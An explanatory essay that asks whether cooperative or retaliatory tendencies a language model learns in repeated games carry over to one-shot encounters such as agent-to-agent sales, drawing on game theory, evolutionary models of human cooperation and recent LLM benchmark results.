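# Do AI dispositions trained in repeated interactions carry over to one-shot encounters?

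## Repeated and one-shot interactions, and what it means for a disposition to carry over

In game theory, a repeated interaction is one in which the same parties meet over several rounds and can respond to what the other did before. A one-shot encounter happens once, between parties who will not meet again and whose conduct no one else will learn of. Cooperation in a repeated interaction often benefits the cooperator because the other party can return it later. People also cooperate in one-shot encounters, where this is not possible, such as when they give tourists accurate directions or tip in restaurants they will never revisit. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, they do so out of habit, because behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life becomes an intuitive default, which deliberation can override.

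The same question arises for AI. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, on tasks that run over many turns, and researchers also train them on games that two copies of a model play for many rounds. People then use such models to deal with parties the models will meet only once. Training on repeated interaction may give a model a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, which observers infer from behaviour. If it does, the model might trust a stranger who has no reason to honour that trust, or punish one it will never meet again.

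### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and their scores depend on both choices. In each cell below, the first number is the score of the player who picks the row.

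| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two play a single round. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns one more point whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about their own points will defect. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

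People have confused the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the one-shot version since the game was invented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) recounts that in early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this left open whether defection would be rational in a single round, because a hundred rounds with the same partner are a different game.

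### When repetition makes cooperation pay

How much a repeated game differs from a one-shot game depends on what the players know about when it will end. If both know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, the tenth is a one-shot game and both should defect in it. Nothing done in the ninth round can change that, so both should defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players rarely follow this reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

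The argument has no place to begin if nobody knows which round is the last. Theorists model this with a continuation probability, δ: the chance, after each round, that the same parties play another. Imagine a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets 4 in the opening round and 1 in every round after it, which comes to

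4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a player gains in the current round by defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. At δ = 1/2 the cooperator expects 6 points and the defector 5. At δ = 1/4 the cooperator expects 4 and the defector about 4.33. A one-shot encounter is the case δ = 0, which is below the threshold.

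Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two players who expect each other to defect still do best to defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe a stricter condition for a player who is unsure of the partner. Cooperating until betrayed, then defecting for good, must still be the better choice when the partner is equally likely to be a permanent defector or a conditional cooperator. With the payoffs above, that requires δ of at least 1/2.

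People respond to δ, and more strongly with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated how often players cooperate in the opening round of a repeated game. For a game with the same relative payoffs as the table, they estimate that players in their first repeated game cooperate 49% of the time when δ is about 0.1 and 62% when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth game, the figures are 20% and 81%. So newcomers cooperate about half the time even when another round is very unlikely. This could be a habit from outside the laboratory or unfamiliarity with the game, and we can't tell which from these estimates.

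The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other party's last move. Against it, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 4 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Defecting is worthwhile only if 4 > 3 + 3δ, so the threshold is again 1/3. Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined. In the closest replication, about twenty years later, it came fourteenth of fifty. It also handles mistakes badly. When two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, each mistake sets off a chain of alternating defections, and with the payoffs above, their long-run average falls from 3 points a round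 to 2.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat makes only its opening move, which is to cooperate. An agent that carried the strategy over unchanged would therefore look like an unconditional cooperator. Its readiness to retaliate could show only in a one-shot game where it moves after seeing what the other player did.

Some of the other standard games have that form. Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, used four of them to measure how people treat strangers:

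- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no move at all.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or reject it, and rejection leaves both with nothing.
- In the trust game, one player can send money to another; the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back.
- In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all.

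In their public goods game, Peysakhovich and Rand multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among four people, so each player got back 0.4 of every unit they paid in. Retaliation means harming a party, or withholding cooperation from it, because of something it did. The clearest one-shot case is rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game, where the responder gives up money to punish someone who will never make them another offer.

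### How a language model learns, and where repetition enters

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the text so far and the model's weights, which are a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these weights. In fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on chosen examples, which makes the answers in those examples more probable.

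In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a sequence of moves, some procedure scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less so. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this feedback on the model's own answers with fine-tuning, which gets a model to reproduce prepared ones. The score can come from the rules of a game or from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. When a task has several steps, a discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the algorithm gives to reward one step later.

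Much of this training involves no second party to cooperate with, as when a model solves a mathematics problem in one reply. Tasks that run over many turns are closer to repeated interaction, because what the model writes early affects how the other side responds later, and the model may be scored only at the end.

Self-play goes further by putting the model on both sides. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The researchers fine-tuned a model to follow a game's rules, created two players from it by giving it two different role instructions, recorded matches between them, and applied reinforcement learning to the recordings. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) extends multi-turn self-play to social conversation. SPIRAL, a self-play method that *Stratagem* (2026) summarises, uses zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is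 the other's loss. These games can't teach cooperation because the players, despite taking many turns against each other, have no common interest.

Repeated social dilemmas matter most here. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Some models played against the current version of themselves, some against a mixture of current and earlier versions, and some against a partner that did not learn. With ordinary reinforcement learning, all the models tested became greedy. With a method that also considers how well the partner is doing, most training runs produced something close to tit-for-tat. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, varied the partners instead. Their agents learned to adapt to each partner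 during an episode, which led them to cooperate.

Neither study can settle whether dispositions carry over to one-shot encounters. Piche and colleagues tested their models only in repeated games, and the adaptation that Weis and colleagues describe requires a history with the partner, which a one-shot encounter lacks. But their results do show that repeated training can teach a model to defect rather than cooperate.

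### A one-shot encounter in practice

Agents already bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got an AI agent, and the agents traded the employees' belongings for a week. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approval along the way. The agents' conduct affected real prices. In parallel runs of the market, one model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38. But these were not one-shot encounters, because the owners were colleagues and the agents posted in shared channels. One participant asked for a gentle negotiator precisely because coworkers were on the other side.

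*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes an encounter between strangers, in which a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over a second-hand bicycle without checking back with its owner. It also reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms on how to represent a client without crushing the other side.

Suppose the two agents in such a sale have never dealt with each other, neither will remember the conversation, and no rating or transcript reaches anyone else. The seller's agent knows that the gears slip, and the buyer's agent knows how much its owner would pay. The sale is then a one-shot prisoner's dilemma: each agent does better by holding back, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are candid than if both hold back. A public review or a developer reading the logs would be enough to change the situation, because someone else would then see how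 the agents behaved.

Because the agents keep no memory, anything they carry over from earlier interactions must be stored in their weights. A model may also behave differently with a new partner if the record of ten earlier rounds is still in its context, but that effect comes from the text and would disappear if the text were deleted.

### Carry-over and its look-alikes

Carry-over is a difference in one-shot behaviour caused by earlier repeated interaction, so showing it requires a comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a model on long repeated games that reward cooperation, and another copy on the same number of rounds in games that nearly always end after one round. They would then put both copies into the same one-shot encounter. If one copy cooperates in 60% of trials and the other in 40%, the training made a difference of 20 percentage points. Carry-over can also reduce cooperation,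 as when a model that learned to defect in repeated games defects against strangers with whom it would otherwise have cooperated.

Peysakhovich and Rand ran this kind of comparison on people. They randomly assigned participants to repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a δ of either 7/8 or 1/8. The games with the lower δ were shorter and also had a greater temptation to defect. Both groups played nearly the same total number of rounds. Because cooperators earn more, the researchers adjusted the starting sums so that neither group ended up much richer. Everyone then played one-shot games with anonymous partners. The two groups behaved differently in these games, but the reason was harder to establish.

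The earlier games might have changed what participants expected of other people. Participants from the long games expected more back in the trust game, 48 units on average against 33, and someone who expects a good return has a selfish reason to send money, even without a habit of trusting. The dictator game rules out most of this explanation, because the recipient has no move to predict. But people may still be more generous to someone they think is generous, so Peysakhovich and Rand ran another version in which the recipients had not taken part in the earlier games and the dictators knew it. With a language model, an experimenter can go further and tell the model what its partner has already done.

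A player may also wrongly believe that the encounter will be repeated. With the payoffs above, an agent that puts the chance of another round above one in three and expects its partner to reciprocate is right to cooperate given those beliefs, though it is mistaken about the facts. Before the model moves, an experimenter can ask it how many rounds there will be, then analyze separately the trials in which it answers wrongly.

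Training could produce either of these beliefs, so comparing two copies of a model is not enough to detect them. A further test is to correct the belief and compare the copies again. If the difference between them disappears, the belief caused it, whereas a difference caused by a carried-over disposition would remain. The remedies may also differ, since a clearer instruction may be enough to fix a false belief, while a disposition may need further training.

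A model may also have tended to cooperate before this training began. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of cooperation, and developers then train them to be helpful. Piche and colleagues found that every model they trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma started out earning more than constant defection would have earned, although they had relabelled the moves A and B because the models had probably read about the game. Cooperation with a stranger after training on repeated games is therefore weak evidence of carry-over unless the same model cooperates less without that training.

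There are three main views of what a clean comparison would find. The first is that repeated interaction builds lasting defaults, so a model keeps trusting, reciprocating or retaliating in encounters where this no longer benefits it. The second is that a capable agent adapts to each encounter, so if it can tell that there will be no further round, it will act on that, whatever it practised before. The third is that a model's behaviour towards strangers depends on which behaviour was rewarded in training and which features of the situation were present at the time.

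## The view that repeated interaction builds lasting defaults

The social heuristics hypothesis, which David Rand and colleagues proposed in 2014, depends on a distinction between intuition and deliberation. In *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) describe intuition as fast and easy but largely insensitive to the particular situation, while deliberation takes more time and effort but can fit the response to it. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life because they will meet most of their partners again, or those partners will tell others what they did. People therefore come to cooperate without checking whether a given partner can ever return the favor. If they stop to deliberate, they may notice that the partner can't, and defect.

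It follows that deliberation should reduce cooperation in one-shot encounters but make little difference in repeated ones, where deliberation and habit lead to the same choice. Researchers have tested this by hurrying people or slowing them down, with disputed results. The default should also depend on a person's history, so someone whose daily dealings rewarded defection should defect by default. Peysakhovich and Rand tried to produce this kind of effect in the laboratory.

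The habit persists despite the mistakes it causes because deliberation takes resources. Bear and colleagues point out that even when deliberation isn't mentally tiring, it takes time and attention away from other decisions. A traveller could work out before every tip whether the waiter will serve them again, but the money saved would hardly be worth the effort.

### Why the two possible mistakes have unequal costs

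Even an agent that could think without time or effort might benefit from cooperating in encounters that look one-shot, because it can't be sure that they are. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, give the example of a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a scarce cab with a stranger, then learns at a job interview the next day that the stranger is the head of the department.

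Suppose that cooperating takes 1 point from the agent who does it and gives the other party 3, and that a repeated relationship lasts eight rounds. The partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent who defects in every round gets 3 points in the first and nothing after that, because the partner stops cooperating. An agent who cooperates throughout gets 3 − 1 = 2 points a round.

| | The interaction lasts one round | The interaction lasts eight rounds |
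|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 16 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |

Mistaking a one-shot encounter for a repeated one loses 3 − 2 = 1 point, while the opposite mistake loses 16 − 3 = 13. If q is the chance that the interaction is repeated, cooperating is better when 13q > 1 − q, or q > 1/14 (about 7%). An agent that is 90% sure it will never see its partner again should therefore still cooperate.

More generally, if cooperating costs c and gives the other party b, and a repeated interaction lasts n rounds, the threshold is

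q > c / ((n − 1)(b − c)).

The denominator is the value of the rounds that a first defection would forfeit. With two rounds the threshold rises to 1/2, and with twenty it falls to 1/38. If only half of all partners reciprocate and the rest always defect, the eight-round threshold doubles to 1/7.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested this reasoning with simulated evolution. In each run, 500 agents played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs and reproduced in proportion to their scores for 10,000 generations. Some pairs played one round and others an uncertain number. Each agent saw only an imperfect cue about which kind of game it was in, then chose either tit-for-tat or permanent defection.

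In one set of runs, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue, but their willingness to act on it could evolve. At first they almost always defected when they believed a game was one-shot. With a benefit of 3 for a cost of 1, half of all games one-shot, and a moderately informative cue, that belief was wrong 16% of the time. The agents evolved to cooperate in 87% of the games they believed to be one-shot when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96% when they averaged ten. With a clearer cue, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, and the agents still cooperated in 47% of these games when repeated games averaged ten rounds. These results fit the formula above, which gives error thresholds of 12.5% for five rounds and 5.6% for ten. The 7% error rate is only just above the ten-round threshold.

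In the other set of runs, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they required could evolve. With the same moderately informative cue, they came to treat about 60% of one-shot games as repeated, and mistook only 1% of repeated games for one-shot ones. So the bias can arise in the agents' motives or in their beliefs, and an observer who sees only their cooperation can't tell which.

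The argument from unequal errors explains how agents could acquire a tendency to cooperate that persists even in encounters that are certainly one-shot, though it gives no reason to cooperate in them. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have produced motives for generosity that operate even when no gain is apparent, because agents with such motives did better on average across all the games they played.

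How much an agent loses by mistakenly defecting also depends on what happens afterward. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, report McNally and Tanner's objection that the simulated defectors could never change course and that tit-for-tat punishes every defection. Suppose instead that an agent defects in the first of the eight rounds, sees that a second round has begun, and cooperates from then on. Against tit-for-tat it gets 3, then −1 while the partner retaliates, then 2 in each of the remaining six rounds. That makes 14 points, only 2 fewer than steady cooperation, and the threshold rises from 1/14 to 1/3. If the partner overlooks the first defection, the agent gets 3 + 7 × 2 = 17 points, so it does better to defect first even when it knows the game is repeated.

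Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, pursued this objection with a wider set of strategies. According to Raihani and Bshary, adding repentant and forgiving strategies greatly reduced the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot games, and sometimes reversed it. Delton and Krasnow strongly disagreed about what this meant, and the title of their reply described Zefferman's work as an independent replication of their own result. The dispute depends on how readily people forgive someone who starts badly, and the original argument holds where first impressions are hard to repair.

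### Bear and Rand's model

The argument from unequal errors leaves out deliberation, which the social heuristics hypothesis depends on. In 2016 Adam Bear and Rand published a model that includes it. Mosleh and Rand (2018) explain how the model works in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*.

Agents meet in pairs. With probability p they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and with probability 1 − p a one-shot one. This p is separate from the continuation probability δ, which applies within a single game. In both kinds of game, an agent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Cooperating takes c = 1 point from the agent and gives its partner b = 4. The repeated game has no end, so the opening round does not affect the average score. In that game, each agent averages b − c = 3 points a round if both play tit-for-tat, and 0 otherwise.

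Before each game, every agent draws a random cost of deliberating, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the cost is no higher than the agent's threshold, T, the agent deliberates, learns whether the game is one-shot or repeated, and can choose accordingly. Otherwise, it uses a single intuitive response for both kinds of game. An agent's strategy consists of four numbers: T, the chance that it plays tit-for-tat on intuition, and the chances that it does so after deliberating in a one-shot game and in a repeated one. Strategies that score well spread through the population by reproduction or imitation.

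Evolution in this model leads to one of two strategies. Intuitive defectors always defect and never deliberate. Dual-process cooperators cooperate by intuition and switch to defection only when they deliberate and the game is one-shot.

The condition for intuitive cooperation comes from comparing gains and losses. Suppose an agent's partners are dual-process cooperators and deliberating is too expensive this time. Cooperating on intuition gains b − c if the game is repeated and loses c if it is one-shot. It is the better response when

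p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b.

With b = 4 and c = 1, more than a quarter of games must be repeated. A dual-process cooperator gains from deliberating only in one-shot games, where it saves c by defecting. These make up 1 − p of all games, so it should deliberate only if doing so reduces its payoff by at most T = c(1 − p).

Intuitive defection is also stable at every value of p, because a lone cooperator among defectors gains nothing. Bear and colleagues tested which strategy evolution favours by comparing the two strategies' scores in a population split equally between them. Dual-process cooperators do better once p passes about 0.3.

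The model also predicts how often agents cooperate in one-shot games, where cooperating doesn't benefit them. If 80% of games are repeated, T is 0.2, so a dual-process cooperator deliberates in 20% of its one-shot games and cooperates in the other 80%. If 40% of games are repeated, it cooperates in 40% of its one-shot games. With these payoffs and costs, the two percentages are always equal, so agents cooperate more in one-shot games when more of their games are repeated.

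Bear and colleagues later relaxed two of the assumptions. First, they let deliberation sometimes give the wrong answer. Agents then use it less, and if repeated games are common enough, they stop using it and cooperate everywhere. Second, they gave intuition an imperfect cue about the kind of game, available without deliberation. If the cue is good enough, agents can evolve to follow it. But if most games are repeated, evolution still favours agents that ignore the cue and always cooperate, because wrongly defecting in a repeated game loses more than wrongly cooperating in a one-shot one. An agent may therefore cooperate by default even though it could perceive which kind of game it is in.

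### What critics dispute

One criticism concerns the seemingly harmless assumption that all deliberation costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Bear and Rand had found that evolution never favours agents who defect on intuition and deliberate to cooperate. Jagau and van Veelen showed in a 2016 seminar in Amsterdam that such agents can evolve if the costs cluster around a middle value. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) gives the full result.

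Whether agents keep deliberating can depend on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. Suppose a fifth of games are repeated and everyone defects on intuition. Deliberating then helps only if the game is repeated and the partner has deliberated too, so it is worth at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, partners who deliberate whenever the cost is below 0.6 do so 60% of the time, which reduces the value of deliberating to 0.36. Agents should then deliberate only when the cost is below 0.36, which reduces the value again, and so on until nobody deliberates. But if nearly all costs are close to 0.4, partners who accept costs up to 0.6 nearly always deliberate. Deliberating is then still worth almost 0.6, which is more than its usual cost, so agents continue to do it.

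Mosleh and Rand accept that the distribution of costs affects which strategies succeed. The criticism does not change the condition for intuitive cooperation, but it means experience of repeated games need not make cooperation the default. If repeated games are a minority, agents may cooperate only after thinking about it.

Jagau and van Veelen also allowed more strategies within the repeated game, and found stable populations in which nobody makes the effort to learn what kind of game it is and players wait to see whether another round comes. As in McNally and Tanner's objection, an agent that can correct itself later has less need to start generously.

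Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that Bear and Rand's model rules out genuine altruists from the start. An altruist would cooperate in a one-shot game even after deliberating, score less than agents who defect, and die out. Yet many people seem to help others out of concern for them, and brain activity associated with reward increases when people give to charity voluntarily. Delton and colleagues partly answer this objection by distinguishing why a motive evolved from what the motive is, since repeated dealings could have favoured people who sincerely care about others. But this doesn't defend the model's prediction that deliberation leads to defection, because someone who sincerely cares may think carefully and still give.

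On a rival account, competition between groups, rather than repeated interaction, led people to cooperate with strangers. In the version Raihani and Bshary describe, groups with cooperative customs outlasted other groups, and the differences between groups persisted because newcomers adopted the customs of the group they joined. Selection could then favour people who cooperated with fellow members and punished defectors even in anonymous one-shot encounters. Supporters of this account doubt that our ancestors dealt only with people they knew, since hunter-gatherers probably met strangers through trade and feuds. They also argue that people can tell one-shot encounters from repeated ones, since people cooperate less when they know an interaction will not be repeated.

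Raihani and Bshary find problems with this account too. Cooperation varies about as much within cultures as between them, which weakens the evidence for competing group customs. The account also predicts generosity towards fellow group members, but participants in anonymous experiments have no particular reason to think the other player belongs to their group. And because people are most likely to meet fellow members again, the two explanations are hard to separate. They may also depend on each other. *Super-additive cooperation*, a University of Lausanne seminar abstract, reports that neither repetition nor group competition reliably supports cooperation on its own when agents can choose how much to give, not just whether to cooperate.

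If group competition fully explains why humans are generous to strangers, that generosity is no precedent for dispositions carrying over from repeated interactions to one-shot encounters. But a habit learned within one lifetime does not depend on how the species came to cooperate.

### The case for expecting the same of AI models

As in these models, training makes behaviour that scores well more common. This need not take generations. In *Assortativity in cognition*, 500 simulated agents learn their intuitive response over 5,000 periods, with the same benefit of 4 and cost of 1. They intuitively cooperate more when agents who rely on intuition are more likely to meet each other.

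Suppose a developer trains a language model only on ten-round games with partners who reciprocate. At first the model sometimes opens with cooperation and sometimes with defection. Games that open with cooperation usually end with higher scores, so the training algorithm makes that opening more probable. This happens only if the discount factor γ is high enough for later rounds to count. At γ = 0, the model would learn to defect.

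Training on repeated games could teach the model either to always open with cooperation or to do so only if more rounds will follow. In every training game more rounds do follow, so both rules produce the same moves and earn the same reward. But the unconditional rule is simpler, because the model doesn't have to track how many rounds remain and base its choice on that. If training tends to find the simpler of two equally successful rules, the model will learn the unconditional one, and this won't show until it meets a partner for a single round.

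Adding some one-shot games to the training might not change the outcome. Suppose that a cue indicates a one-shot game and is right with probability y, whichever kind of game it is. If partners cooperate in repeated games, cooperating in spite of the cue earns more when

p(1 − y)(b − c) > (1 − p)yc.

With b = 4 and c = 1, a cue that is right 75% of the time is worth ignoring once more than half of the games are repeated. A cue that is right 95% of the time is worth ignoring once more than about 86% of them are. A perfectly reliable cue is always worth following, but the gain may be small. If one game in a hundred is one-shot, a model that cooperates in every game loses only 0.01 points per game on average. Training may be slow to correct such a small loss, especially when scores vary widely from game to game.

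If the agent selling the second-hand bicycle learned in long negotiations that the other side returns candour, it might mention the slipping gears to a buyer's agent that then conceals its owner's top price. Retaliation could carry over in the same way. Rejecting a poor offer can help in repeated bargaining because it leads to better offers later, but in a single sale it may lose the owner an acceptable deal without teaching the other side anything.

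The argument applies equally to defection. In Bear and Rand's model, intuitive defection is stable no matter how common repeated games are. The models that Piche and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy in repeated games, and on this view they should also be greedy towards strangers.

### Where the analogy may fail

People form their defaults over years of varied dealings with family, shopkeepers, colleagues and strangers. Fine-tuning on one game lacks that variety, and it is unclear whether this strengthens or weakens the default. A model that was never trained on one-shot games has had no chance to learn to treat them as an exception, which should strengthen its default. But it may have learned something much narrower than a habit of trust, such as choosing a particular option in games laid out in a particular format, and that might never affect how it handles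 a bicycle sale.

Self-play also differs in that both players have the same weights. Mosleh and Rand placed Bear and Rand's agents in a network where each one met only its neighbours and sometimes copied their strategies. Agents with similar strategies clustered together, so intuitive cooperation spread more easily and deliberation declined. With very few neighbours, cooperation prevailed even when games were rarely repeated. Self-play looks like the extreme case of this clustering, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make use of it, because the algorithm treats the other player's behaviour as fixed when it adjusts one player's moves. Defecting in a single round therefore still scores better, and cooperation has to come from how the partner responds in later rounds.

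A more serious difficulty is that a language model may need little or no deliberation to recognise a one-shot game. In Bear and Rand's model, dual-process cooperators cooperate in one-shot games only when finding out the kind of game would take too much effort. If it never took any effort, they would deliberate every time and defect in every one-shot game, and the carry-over would vanish. A language model processes the whole prompt before it answers, so reading a sentence that says there will be only one round takes almost no extra computation. Written reasoning does take time and computing power, and a developer who penalised long answers in training would create a similar pressure against deliberation. Even so, a short prompt may give the answer away without any reasoning. The argument for carry-over in AI therefore rests mainly on the other two mechanisms, uncertainty about whether the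 encounter is really one-shot and training that never rewarded the model for checking.

Finally, a language model has probably read about the prisoner's dilemma before any training on games, whereas people don't begin life having read about it. Examples of cooperation in its training text could give it a human default without any repeated interaction of its own. But the same text includes textbooks explaining that defection is the better choice in a single round. A model fine-tuned on long games might therefore give the textbook answer when a prompt describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but still be too trusting in a sale that the prompt doesn't describe as one.

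## The view that a capable agent treats each encounter on its own terms

A language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its behaviour also depends on the prompt. A model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything the model can read. Under a single policy, a model can cooperate when the prompt describes ten rounds and defect when it describes one. Training on repeated games rewards certain moves in those games and doesn't penalise playing differently elsewhere. So if a prompt states that two parties will meet once and that nobody else will learn what they did, a capable agent can act on that, whatever it did in earlier repeated play.

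The argument from unequal errors gives such an agent no reason to cooperate. With eight-round relationships, that argument favoured cooperation only when the chance of meeting again was above about 7%. An agent that reads there will be one round, and is 98% sure the statement is true, puts that chance at only 2% and should defect. It would cooperate out of habit only if it doubted what it read or failed to use it.

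A capable agent can still be unselfish. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. An agent that values the other's points at more than a third of its own should therefore cooperate in every round, whether the game has one round or many. Experimenters often tell the model to maximise its own points so that they can count one-shot cooperation as a mistake. They then learn what the model does with that goal, but not what it would do if nobody had given it one.

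### Backward induction from a known last round

The first section gave the argument that players should defect in every round of a game of known length, which game theorists call backward induction. The argument demands much more of players in early rounds than in late ones. In the last of ten rounds, a player only has to notice that no round follows. To defect in the ninth, the player must also expect the partner to defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth. To defect in the eighth, the player must expect the partner to have worked this out too, and defecting in the first round requires a chain of nine expectations.

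A capable player may doubt that chain and cooperate early on. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat for all ten rounds. With the payoffs from the first section, constant defection earns 4 + 9 = 13 points, constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating nine times before defecting in the last round earns 31. If the partner always defects, the constant defector gets 10 points, and a player who opens with cooperation and then copies the partner gets 9. If r is the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation is better when

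31r + 9(1 − r) > 13r + 10(1 − r), or r > 1/19.

A player who sees a 6% chance that its partner reciprocates has enough reason to cooperate early in a game of known length. Early cooperation therefore doesn't show that the player has failed to account for the game's end.

The last round is more informative because a player that cares only about its own points has no reason to cooperate there, whatever it believes about its partner. It is also the part of a repeated game most like a one-shot encounter, though the partner is not a stranger and the earlier rounds are still in the model's context.

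### What theory predicts for agents that learn about their partner

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks what happens when reasoning agents play each other indefinitely without special training for it. The benchmark is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

Kang's agent starts with beliefs about its opponent's strategy and updates them by Bayes' rule after every round. It then picks a strategy at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plays the best response to it. Kang chose this design because language models sample their answers and don't reliably maximise expected payoff.

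Acting on a single draw has a cost, and the proof puts a limit on it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives probability pₖ to strategy k, it loses at most

D = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

which is the chance that two independent draws would differ. An agent that is 60% confident in tit-for-tat and 40% in permanent defection has D = 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. At 99% and 1%, D is about 0.02. As rounds accumulate, the remaining doubt about how to respond disappears, and Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Agents that predict only the opponent's next move, and respond to that, reach just the equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is mutual defection.

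The proof has demanding conditions. The opponent's real strategy must be on the finite list the agent considers, and play must eventually distinguish it from any strategy that calls for a different response. The proof also does not cover games such as rock-paper-scissors. Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, matched the theory in five repeated games.

Over repeated interactions, evidence about the current partner eventually outweighs an agent's initial beliefs, but a one-shot encounter ends before that can happen. Those beliefs don't affect the best choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the best response to every strategy, but they do in a one-shot trust game. The experimenter triples the money sent, so sending it is profitable if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount, and a sender facing a stranger has only its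 initial beliefs to go on. If a model had learned from long games that receivers usually return half, its best response to that belief would be to send everything. The model would be judging the encounter on its own terms, but its expectations could still be wrong.

### What models do in a single round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether current models recognise a one-shot dilemma. Six models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both sides chose at once, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one collects a bonus at the other's expense. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times.

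In single rounds, the recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off) consistently defected, usually in every trial. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, still cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it contributed in only about a fifth of cases. Even its cooperation may not have been trust, since in some answers it identified the better choice and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

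The same models earned higher payoffs when the games were repeated, with a δ of 0.8 and the last three rounds visible. On the scale Tewolde and colleagues used, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 in repeated games, so these models do not apply the same level of cooperation everywhere.

Cooperation fell again when the partner changed every round. Average cooperation was 0.32 when players could see a new partner's recent record, and 0.23 when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Future partners would learn what a player had done, so these weren't one-shot encounters. In theory, players can sustain cooperation under these conditions if enough rounds are likely to follow. The models erred by cooperating too little, whereas we would expect them to be too generous to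 partners they were unlikely to meet again if repeated dealings had given them a general habit of trust.

This is good evidence that recent models can distinguish a single round from repeated interaction and act on the difference. It is weaker evidence about agents in use, because the instruction to maximise points gave the models a specific goal. An agent whose owner asks it to sell a bicycle at a fair price has more room to fall back on default behaviour.

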